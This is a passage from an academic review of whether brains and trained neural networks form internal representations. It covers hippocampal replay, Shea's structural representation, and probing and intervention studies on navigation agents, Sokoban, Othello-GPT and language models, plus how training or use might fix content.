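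In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) separated the direction of the goal from the direction of movement by recording from rats in a "Honeycomb" maze. A rat waits on a platform for about ten seconds, then two neighbouring platforms rise and it steps onto one of them. It repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal platform, usually by an indirect route. The team decoded 137,651 sweeps from five rats, using about 105 place cells in each. The sweeps pointed most consistently towards the goal, less so in the direction of movement, and only weakly in the direction of the head. They pointed towards the goal even when the rat was moving away from it. When the experimenters changed the goal for four of the rats, the sweeps favoured the new goal over the old one.

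In the last five seconds of each wait, the sweeps matched the goal's direction more closely before correct choices than before wrong ones, even after the team allowed for the rat's distance from the goal. But a sweep's direction did not predict which way the rat would move next, so the sweeps don't seem to be just rehearsals of the next step.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in older recordings of four rats that alternated between searching for food at random places and returning to a fixed "home" well. The bias towards the home well was about twice as strong on the return trips. They also examined 537 replay events recorded while rats stood still in the Honeycomb maze. These sequences tended to run towards the goal, although the maze offered no direct path to it, so they did not simply repeat earlier walks.

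This evidence shows that the sequences are about somewhere the rat is not, but it is weaker evidence that the rat uses them to find its way. The comparison of correct and incorrect choices is based on five animals, and the sequences could be a product of a decision made elsewhere in the brain. The team's own computer model reproduces the sequences only when it receives an input that already points towards the goal. If the brain works the same way, the goal's direction comes from something other than the relations among place cells.

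Silencing the cells gives better evidence about causes. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2026) describes rats trained to find food in one of six sand-filled wells, with the correct well changing from day to day. One group started from different sides of the arena and had to know where the well was relative to the room. The other group started from the same box throughout a session and could learn a direction relative to their own bodies. When curtains hid the room, the first group's performance fell to chance, while the second group did as well as before.

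In the ten seconds before a rat left its start box, cells for distant wells were active. Cells for the correct well were more likely to be active before correct choices than before mistakes. The team used light to silence part of the hippocampus while other rats waited in the box. This made the nine rats that relied on the room choose less accurately, but had no effect on the eight that relied on their own bodies. The light also had no effect on 11 control rats whose cells were not sensitive to it. Silencing the cells for the whole trial did not make choices significantly worse than silencing them only in the box.

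This is good evidence that rats need the hippocampus when they choose a destination on a map-like basis. But the light silenced the cells themselves rather than disrupting only the relations among them. Silencing them would impair a rat's choices even if its hippocampus simply stored the fact that today's food is in the third well. The imaging method was also too slow to show whether the cells fired in sequence.

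Other findings suggest that some replay serves purposes other than choosing the next route:

- *The hippocampus as a generative model* reviews work in which replay predicted where rats went next, but also work in which it was unrelated to the next choice. In the latter, it favoured places that had been rewarding before or that the rat had not visited recently.
- *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) reports recordings from three rats after a task. The pattern of replay suggested that the brain was updating its expectations of reward.
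- *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* describes, as its title indicates, animals that could take new routes to a familiar goal without this part of the brain.

Computer models show that planning by sequences is at least feasible. In *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory*, a simulated network produces new routes over familiar ground without storing whole journeys. *Exploring replay* (2025) explains replay through unvisited places as a way for an agent to work out what it might gain by exploring them. None of these experiments ran the direct test in animals, which would be to alter the links between place cells while leaving each cell's preferred place unchanged. If a rat then took whichever route the altered links made shortest, it would be using the relations between the cells.

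Shea accepts that the evidence is "not yet conclusive". He mentions an alternative, the successor representation, which stores how much the animal can expect to visit other places after each place. A rat could use these stored values without running through a sequence. Shea would still count them as representations, but his main example of structural representation would be in doubt.

### Are maps different in kind from detectors?

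William Ramsey denied that detectors are representations but accepted that map-like states are. Gładziejewski (2015) develops this idea in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*. On this account, a mechanism is representational if part of it resembles its target in structure, guides action, and can work when separated from the target, and if the system can detect errors. Gładziejewski agrees with Ramsey that mere detectors do not qualify.

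Morgan argues that detectors and maps are not two kinds of state, since whatever meets the conditions for one also meets those for the other. A thermostat's metal strip shows why this is plausible. Its possible degrees of curl are ordered in the same way as the temperatures, so even this detector has a structural correspondence with its target. Conversely, a map in an animal's head usually depends on causal contact with the world, as the delays in the corridor example depended on earlier walks. Morgan thinks that maps seem special because people confuse them with the mental models involved in memory and imagination, and that even plants have structural representations. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, similarly classes structural representations with thermometers and clocks, which are often one-dimensional.

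Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, reach a related conclusion by examining two supposed advantages of maps. One is that maps have more determinate content than detectors. The corridor map casts doubt on this, because its delays would fit any other four places joined by corridors of the same lengths. The map is tied to these four places because being in them activates a, b, c and d, just as a detector is activated by what it detects.

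The other supposed advantage is that a map's content affects what happens. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that similarity to the target causes success, so changing the degree of similarity changes how well the system does. If someone lengthened the delay between c and d from 30 ms to 70 ms, the animal would take the longer route through B. But a thermostat passes a similar test. If its strip curled the wrong way at some temperatures, the strip's shape would match the temperature less well, and the heating would be worse.

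Shea's sensitivity condition better distinguishes the thermostat from the animal in the corridors, because it picks out a real difference in how they work. The thermostat uses one degree of curl at a time, and the order of the series matters only across different occasions. The animal uses relations among several states to make a single choice, and it could not determine which route is shorter from any one of those states alone.

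The difference between detectors and structural representations may be one of degree. When *E. coli* compares the present and recent concentrations of a chemical, a relation between two of its internal states matches a relation between the two concentrations and affects how the bacterium swims. By Shea's definition, that is arguably a very small structural representation. Shea can accept a difference of degree because he thinks detectors represent too. It is more awkward for anyone who follows Ramsey in denying that detectors represent, since they need the distinction to separate representations from everything else. Artiga doubts that the concept of structural representation, on any interpretation, can play the role recent philosophers have given it.

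### Objections to Shea's theory

The neuroscientist John Krakauer thinks Shea's conditions are too weak because they count states that simply carry a signal from input to behaviour. For Krakauer, real representation requires at least a model that can work while decoupled from the world. Shea replies that Krakauer confuses how we can tell that a system has representations with what makes it have them. We need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, yet the structures the theory describes are present on earth too. Similarly, Shea says, representation is easiest to recognise in planning with an offline map, but the features that make it representation also occur in simpler systems.

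Shea also says that not everything that behaves flexibly meets his conditions. A frog with its brain destroyed can still wipe an irritant off many parts of its body, using different limbs. If it does this with only a collection of separate reflexes, its success doesn't depend on representations, even though the outcome looks robust. Two animals could behave identically while only one had representations, and researchers would have to examine their internal processes to find out which.

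This only partly answers the charge that the theory includes too much. Shea admits that representation may explain little or nothing extra in some of the simplest cases. He argues that representations "are not posited, they are discovered", because the same pattern of stabilised outcomes and internal processing occurs in both simple and complex systems. Someone who shares Burge's view of bacteria can accept that the pattern is real and still ask why its simplest instances should count as being *about* anything.

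A second reviewer, Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defends an account of content that does not appeal to function. According to Shea's reply, Rupert objects that cognitive scientists explain much more than success and failure, such as how a recently seen word speeds up a response. Shea answers that such effects often depend on the vehicle rather than its content, while other cases, such as delusions, are failures that misrepresentation helps to explain. He adds that "success" does not imply approval, since an accurate representation can guide a stabbing as well as a rescue.

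Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, objects to the comparison on which Shea's case for content depends. Shea contrasts explanations that mention content with ones that list each local cause, from the signal at the senses to the movement of a limb. Such a list omits the fact that a rat reaches the same place by many routes. Salay points out that there are other alternatives, including dynamical theories like van Gelder's, which describe patterns in the behaviour of a whole system without mentioning representations. Shea's comparison doesn't show that explanations that mention content are better than these theories.

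Salay also argues that Shea assumes content is real instead of establishing it. Philosophers who treat content as a useful description agree that the cells and their connections are real, and deny only that the cells literally bear content. Altering the links between a rat's place cells would not refute them, even if the rat then took the route Shea's theory predicts. That result would show that the rat uses the relations among its cells, which both sides could accept.

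## Do trained artificial agents form internal states that stand in for what they cannot observe?

Researchers can change the links between cells and nothing else much more easily in an artificial neural network than in a rat's brain, because every internal value is a number they can read, copy or overwrite. They can also control exactly what the network senses. Theorems about capable agents leave open whether agents form stand-ins for what they cannot observe, but this access and control let researchers look for them, as long as they agree on what would count as finding one.

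### Criteria for a learned state

Yetman proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state $R$ to represent a feature $z$:

1. Information: $R$ carries information about $z$.
2. Exploitability: the system can use that information, so that its behaviour towards $z$ can depend on $R$.
3. Behaviour: using the information enables robust behaviour towards $z$, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances.
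4. Role: $R$ is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The last condition rules out things that a state carries information about but that don't matter to how it is used. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink used to print it, but a driver doesn't use the map for anything involving ink, so for the driver it represents only the streets.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for representation. The state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible in principle for the state to misrepresent the property. The third criterion is worth keeping because mutual information doesn't register error, as in the case of the rewired super-sunflower. Yetman leaves it out because a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with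 an inaccurate one. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and one who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about every other street. These examples show that accuracy doesn't explain success by itself, but they are no objection to requiring that error be possible.

Neither list requires the feature to be absent, so a network could meet every condition for a feature that is in its input. It would then have a representation of that feature but not a stand-in for it. For each experiment, we therefore also have to check what was missing from the network's input.

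### How probes and interventions work

A probe is a simple model trained to read a feature off a network's internal activity. Suppose a network steers the robot in the T-maze, and two of its units have the values (3, 1) after a light on the left and (1, 3) after a light on the right. A probe that subtracts the second value from the first gets +2 or −2, and can report the light's side from the sign. More generally, a linear probe computes a score for each possible answer $k$,

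$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of the network's internal values and $w_k$ is a list of weights found in training. The probe gives the answer with the highest score.

As Harding explains, a probe's accuracy puts a lower limit on the mutual information between the state and the feature, so a successful probe shows that the state carries the information, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also perform computations that the network cannot. In the earlier example of two cells whose firing jointly indicates where food is, a probe with an extra stage of processing could decode the location perfectly, even if nothing in the animal could. Researchers therefore prefer small linear probes, and compare them with probes that read the raw input or an untrained network.

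A probe may also pick up the wrong feature. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the internal activity of the language model LLaMA. The probes did well on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently picked up something that correlated with truth in the training examples. A probe's failure is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may store it in a format that the probe can't decode.

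An intervention changes the state to test its effect on behaviour. Suppose the robot's units are at (3, 1) after a light on the left, and a researcher adds (−2, +2) to make them (1, 3). If the robot then turns right, the units affect its behaviour as we would expect from their supposed content.

In one of the two kinds of intervention Harding describes, a researcher removes some information from a system to test whether the system uses it, and checks that probes for other properties still give the same results. If the system uses the information, its output should get worse in a particular way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at a probability of 99 per cent and "are" at 1 per cent. Removing the information that the subject is singular should bring both to about 50 per cent. If the model switched to "was" instead, the intervention would have damaged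 something else.

A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the state. Suppose a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects this is because an internal state classes "waltzes" as a verb. If pushing that state towards "noun" makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, that supports the diagnosis. This test is useful because it applies to a single mistake, whereas a probe's accuracy is an average over many cases.

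Interventions can mislead as well. If behaviour doesn't change, the network may have a second copy of the information. If behaviour does change, the intervention may have altered other information stored in the same units, or just disrupted the network. Random changes of the same size control for disruption.

### Crossing a house without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to find their way through simulated copies of real houses without sight, hearing or touch. Each agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It could move forward 25 cm, turn ten degrees either way, or stop. A recurrent neural network, which passes memory values from each step to the next, chose the actions. Training rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal and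 for reaching it. Nothing in the network was designed to hold a map.

The blind agents reached the goal 95 per cent of the time in houses that were new to them. Wijmans and colleagues also scored each trip by how close it came to the shortest route, counting failures as zero. On this measure, the blind agents averaged 63 per cent and an agent with a depth camera averaged 83 per cent. A simple rule of heading for the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46 per cent, even with outside help in choosing which way to turn at each wall.

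Unlike a desert ant, these agents always received their own position and the goal's, so they didn't need a home vector. Their input did not include the layout of the house. An agent could detect a wall only by trying to move and not getting as far as usual, and that signal was gone a step later. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal, while agents with memory did better the more of the past it covered, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 m of travel. A linear probe of the memory identified with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Just ten of the 3,072 memory values were enough for 96 per cent accuracy.

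Wijmans and colleagues then copied the memory of an agent that had reached its goal into a second agent, which had to make the same trip from the same starting point. The second agent avoided the first agent's detours and scored 85 per cent for efficiency. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start. Second agents given a blank memory, or one that an untrained network had built up along the same route, scored about 13 points lower. So the memory's contents seem to account for about 13 of the 22 points by which the second agent beat the first.

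The transplant shows that the first agent's memory contained information about the house that second agents could use. It is weaker evidence about how the first agent used that information, because the second agents were trained with transplanted memories and in that respect were like elaborate probes. A more specific test of content would add a non-existent wall to an agent's memory and check whether the agent walked around the supposed wall.

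The team also trained a decoder to draw floor plans from the memories. The overlap between the decoded and true plans averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for memories from an untrained network. Some of this success came from what the decoder had learned about houses in general. If an agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent's past positions were harder to recover from the memories if those positions were on loops that had led nowhere. This may partly explain the shortcuts, because removing the loops from a route shortens it. But the second agents also took shortcuts through places that the first had never visited, which a trimmed record wouldn't explain.

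Surprisingly, the team found no conclusive evidence of such maps in the memories of agents with depth cameras. They suspect these agents could succeed in simpler ways. That would fit Brooks's view of stored models, but failing to decode a map is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Later studies suggest that whether a map forms depends on the training. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studied simulated agents that had to keep themselves fed and watered. The ordered spatial structure disappeared when the agents were no longer also trained to predict their own position. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) describes a model trained on the paths of real mice. The model formed spatially organised internal states when the mice had explored widely, but not when they had mostly pursued rewards.

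*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) tested more directly whether an internal state had replaced the signals that produced it. The models were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and they received a path as a list of moves. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can refer back to the whole list at every step, so it may not need to store a position. The researchers erased the internal values for all the past moves, starting at later and later layers. For simple there-and-back paths, a model trained on foraging got 65 per cent right when the erasure began at the first layer and 100 per cent when it began at the second. By the eighth layer, it had apparently combined the moves into a state that could guide it without them. Models trained to find shortest paths also kept track of position, but they continued to rely on the list.

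### Plans for a visible puzzle

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent must push four boxes onto four targets in a grid of 64 squares. It can push but not pull, so one bad move may make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game without any built-in component for predicting the results of its actions. The agent can see the whole board, so only the future is hidden from it.

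The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 values for every square of the board, and runs through them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. Each probe saw only the 32 values for that square and had only 160 weights, but the probes did far better than others that read the board directly. When the team drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the team made the agent wait five moves before acting, as one would expect if it spent the time improving a plan.

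To test whether the plans guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the agent's internal values for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction where the long route began. The routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the team added random weights of a similar size.

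| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights made the agent take the long route surprisingly often, and their effect varied greatly between sets, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough to change the route. But the probe's weights worked much better at every layer. In the illustrated examples, the decoded plan also changed to the long route, which suggests that the intervention worked by changing the plan.

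These states meet Yetman's four conditions, but it is less clear how they could be false. Suppose a state represents that the agent will step onto a certain square from the left. If changing the state makes the agent do so, the state has made itself true. It is then more like a command, or one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, than a description. Error is easier to identify in the agent's plans for boxes. If the planned route for a box is blocked, the box won't reach the target that way, whatever the agent intends. Bush and colleagues show the agent starting to form such a route and then replacing it with a longer one that works. They also altered its plans to steer it towards a solution in levels it normally failed, and report that its behaviour changed as expected. This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, although a plan that fails to solve a puzzle may be a bad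 plan rather than a false belief.

### A board that the model never saw

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player must know the colour of every disc on the board. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Yetman reports that up to 99.99 per cent of its moves were legal. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without a quarter of the possible games still scored 99.98 per cent on ordinary games.

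In Clark and Toribio's terms, the board is unruly rather than absent. The list of moves completely determines which discs are where, and the transformer can consult the whole list at each step. But no single move reveals the colour of a disc, and no signal ever arrives from a board. In the setup that *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes, the training data was 20 million random games generated by computer, so no physical board ever existed. (Whether the model's states are then about boards or only about lists of moves is a question about what training can fix.)

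Li and colleagues could recover the board from the model's internal values, and when they edited those values, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. However, their probes were non-linear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a probe might have computed the board itself. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues largely removed this worry by showing that linear probes could read the board if each square was labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for black has to combine two facts in a way that no weighted sum can, as in the case of the two firing cells. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the model's internal values, and its predicted moves changed to match.

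*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that this is strong evidence because the list of moves stays the same, so the change in the predictions has to come from the internal state. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds two safeguards. The edited board must have no disconnected groups of discs, since these could never arise in a real game. Its legal moves must also differ from those on the original board, because otherwise a model that ignored the edit could pass.

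Two other recent studies examined how the model stores the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes identified the contents of squares with 99.4 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed the information these probes had used and trained new ones, the new probes did no better than chance, at 33 per cent. The researchers concluded that the model has only one representation of the board, though the result shows only that the layer contained no second copy that a linear probe could read. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied models trained on several versions of the rules. A probe trained on the classic game could be used to edit boards in one of the variants about as accurately as the variant's own probe, even though the two probes' weights were only moderately similar. Comparing probes' weights can therefore underestimate how similarly two representations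 function.

In Othello-GPT, a probe can also find information that the model doesn't need for its prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, the model often computes its next move before it computes the board state. A probe on a later layer would still read the board correctly, but that board state forms too late to guide the prediction.

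### Language models that navigate and plan

Othello-GPT and the Sokoban agent each learned a single game, but in 2026 researchers applied similar methods to general-purpose language models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on spatial tasks that required it to work through a series of instructions. When the researchers replaced some of the model's internal values with those for a different spatial situation, its answers shifted towards the path that would have followed from that situation. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and small in the final layers, even though these are closest to the output. Removing the internal features most relevant to space reduced accuracy by 29 per cent on orientation tasks and 14.5 per cent on the instruction tasks, while removing unrelated features made almost no difference.

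Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids drawn in text. They used non-linear probes to recover a coarse map from the model's internal values, showing roughly where the agent and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned about its next move, its internal values contained less information about the layout and more about the move.

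The model could see the entire grid at every step, so this map didn't have to stand in for anything, and the study doesn't test memory for hidden features. Arghal and colleagues chose this design partly because language-model agents, including frontier models, did badly and kept retracing their steps when they could see only part of a grid. Newer models may do better. The study does suggest looking for misrepresentation in moves that are wrong for the real grid but right for the decoded map. If correcting the map also corrected the move, the model would pass Harding's test.

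A word that a language model has not yet produced is absent in the same sense as the future of a Sokoban puzzle. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies in which language models choose a later part of their output before producing the words that lead up to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a case in which the model represents this later part in advance as a goal and uses it to shape the intervening words.

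Some interventions on larger models are harder to interpret. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found an internal feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge unprompted and described itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks that features like this probably meet all four conditions. The result shows that the feature can affect the model's output, but a value so far outside the normal range is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use.

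### Success without a coherent model

A system can do a task well without the representation one would expect. Yetman gives the example of Maha, who has to collect her children from school by an unfamiliar route. She might have a map, but she might also try every road, or happen to live in a town where always turning right gets her there. The language model BERT used a similar shortcut to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. That rule worked on common test sets but would accept "the cat chased the dog" as following from "the dog chased the cat", and BERT failed when researchers chose examples to expose it. Yetman points out that whether success is robust depends on the range of circumstances considered. BERT may well have had a representation that explained its success on the usual test sets,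 but it would have represented which words the sentences shared rather than whether one followed from the other.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem with maps in 2024. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and almost all the turns the models gave were valid. But when the team reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets that couldn't exist. The models also performed much worse when they had to handle detours. A model like this may represent many individual junctions accurately without having one consistent map of the city. Probes that test one junction at a time would then make it look as if the model had such a map.

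The evidence is stronger for Othello-GPT. It predicted legal moves even in games from the quarter of the game tree left out of its training, and when researchers edited its activations to correspond to a different board, its predictions changed to match that board. Neither result rules out a mixture of local rules, but those rules would have to use something inside the model that changes as the board does.

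### How matching can become trivial

Some researchers go further than reading one feature and use a method called causal abstraction to try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has an internal variable that is true for one input and false for another. A researcher runs the network on both inputs, copies the activity that supposedly corresponds to the variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. To find that activity, the researcher usually trains a mapping that translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables and back.

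Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for that task, roughly because a network usually gives each input its own pattern of activity. A sufficiently complex mapping can be trained to distinguish these patterns, assign each one the value the algorithm requires, and, after a swap, translate the result into a pattern that produces the right output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

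The team showed that this happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. With a complex mapping, the algorithm matched language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. With a linear mapping, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and it varied roughly in line with the model's performance.

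Interventions still have some value despite this result. The perfect match is a form of overfitting, and when the team tested a complex mapping on names that weren't in its training data, it failed. A mapping that works on new cases is therefore much better evidence. Sutter and colleagues still see a dilemma, because restricting mappings to linear ones avoids the trivial matches but assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't.

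This problem affects the experiments to different degrees. Bush and colleagues' probes had only 160 weights each and were trained on ordinary play, yet they could be used to steer the agent in specially built levels, so it is hard to see how the probes could have supplied the plans. The problem is similarly small for the linear edits to Othello-GPT's board. It is more serious for the maps that Arghal and colleagues recovered from GPT-OSS-20B, because recovering them required non-linear probes. It is also more serious for the floor plans that Wijmans and colleagues decoded, although a comparison with an untrained network shows that training added something, and the memory transplants don't depend on the decoder.

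## What fixes the content of a state acquired by training?

Othello-GPT's internal record of the discs guides its predictions, but the record could be about a board or only about lists of moves. According to teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on its function. Othello-GPT has no ancestors that survived by playing Othello, so if its states have functions, those functions came from its training or from the people who built and use it.

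### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Training changes a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. The usual method is gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures how bad the network's output is, and each step moves every weight $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot in the T-maze receives a signal of +1 when the light is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The robot multiplies the signal by a single weight $w$, and the product should equal the signal, so the squared error is $(w-1)^2$. If $w$ starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the first step takes $w$ to 0.2 and the second to 0.36. After twenty steps it is about 0.99.

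Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), describe training as artificial selection because it tends to retain weights that reduce error, much as natural selection tends to retain traits that increase fitness. They also note that the two differ crucially, because mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) raises the same objection to counting gradient descent as selection.

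A trait can have a selected function without having arisen by chance, as long as one of its effects explains why it is there. The lack of rival variants in gradient descent is therefore a more serious difference from natural selection than the lack of randomness. The robot's weight moved to 0.2 because a slight increase from 0 *would* reduce the error, not because a weight of 0.2 had ever done well. But once the weight is close to 1, it stays there because of what it does, since any drift would produce errors and the next training steps would reverse the drift. So the case for attributing functions is good for weights that training has stabilised and weaker for weights that are still changing.

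Individual learning resembles training more closely than evolution does, because it changes one system instead of sorting a population. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a bird that pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty and learns to peck at them selectively. Feedback has strengthened the link between a visual state and pecking because that state correlated with red pellets. On Dretske's theory, the state therefore comes to represent red pellets. Butlin argues that in evolution, animal learning and machine learning, feedback from an environment determines which features of a population or system persist.

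Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning them is not the leak's function. Butlin follows Shea, who lists particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than defining functions by persistence in general. Butlin adds that learning procedures themselves have functions, which come from evolution or engineers. This helps to exclude the gas leak, but it makes functions in artificial networks depend partly on their designers' purposes.

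### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes relying on people's purposes alone. On this account, a system's "deployment function" is to do whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if its training only rewarded predicting text. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

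The philosopher C. Hurshman has objected that engineers don't know what most parts of a trained network do, so they can't intend those parts to do it. The reply is an analogy with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming plates was still the minerals' function.

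The main argument for deployment functions is that they match what researchers want to know. Someone who looks inside a model to predict its failures cares about the job it does now, which may not be the job it was trained for. This is a good reason to study present use, but a weaker reason to think that present use fixes content. A doctor also cares about what a patient's heart is doing now, but doesn't suppose that this concern gives the heart its function.

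Deployment functions also make content depend on the user. Suppose a teacher uses a model to answer geography questions, while a linguist uses it to estimate how often people get them wrong. When the model produces a common mistake, it does what the linguist needs but not what the teacher needs, so the same internal state could be both correct and mistaken. That may be acceptable for a tool like a fuel gauge, which also gets its function from people. But people's intentions already have content, so this approach can't explain where content comes from in the first place.

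### Copied, retrained and accidental networks

Almost every language model that people use is a copy. A company trains one set of weights and loads it onto many machines, most of which took no part in the training. The copy has its weights because they reduced errors in the original. If functions come from selection, the copy's states can therefore have functions without the copy itself being trained, just as a newborn's heart has the function of pumping because of what earlier hearts did.

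In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reason similarly about models that handle images by connecting a visual system to a language model with frozen weights. If the language model's states were already about the world, the combined system inherits this. Butlin's account of agency seems stricter, because it concerns particular implementations and requires that the system has undergone learning. Read literally, it would exclude a fresh copy. But Butlin also holds that an agent remains an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because past learning still explains what it does, and that reason applies to copies too.

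Retraining is harder to assess. Suppose a robot's network in the T-maze sets its switch to "up" after a light on the left, and the robot then turns left, where the reward is. Engineers move the reward to the arm opposite the light and train the network again. The switch still goes up after a light on the left, but now it makes the robot turn right. On Millikan's theory, "up" used to mean that the reward was on the left and now means that it is on the right. If we extend Neander's theory of perception to the switch, retraining doesn't change what "up" means, which is that the light was on the left.

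On the first trial after the change, the robot turns left and finds nothing. If training fixes content, the switch is wrong, since only the old training explains how the robot uses it. After enough trials with the new arrangement, the same setting is right, though there may be no exact trial on which its meaning changes. On the deployment account, the robot's job changes as soon as the engineers want something different, but the switch does not yet contribute to the new job, so it is unclear whether it is malfunctioning or has no function.

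The third case is a network version of Swampman. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one. It would produce the same text, but they hold that its states would not be about anything, because nothing in its past makes some outputs successes and others failures. They also imagine a model trained only to predict text that happens to have the same weights as a model people also trained to be truthful. Its states could have whatever content prediction alone can give them, but not the content that training for truthfulness gave the other model's states.

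Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief further training would start to give the Swamp LLM's states content. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, attribute the same view to Shea. If the Swamp LLM already does its task almost perfectly, its errors are tiny and training barely changes its weights. It seems odd that so small a change would give content to states that had none. A defender can answer that feedback now explains why the weights stay as they are, just as it explains why the T-maze robot's weight stays near 1.

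| Network | If training gives states their functions | If use gives states their functions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a trained network | Same functions as in the original | Depends on what people use the copy for |
| Retrained network | Old functions, until new training changes how the network uses its states | New functions, once its states contribute to the new job |
| Chance match | None at first | Some as soon as people put it to use |

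Butlin considers a more realistic pair of networks that behave alike. The first learns a game by reinforcement learning, in which the network's actions affect what it sees next and rewards reinforce the actions that lead to them. Engineers train the second to copy the first network's moves from a list of correct answers. Butlin thinks that both networks can have parts with functions, but that only the first has a goal, because only its training was sensitive to how an action leads to later rewards. The second had the same kind of training as a network that labels photographs.

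### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

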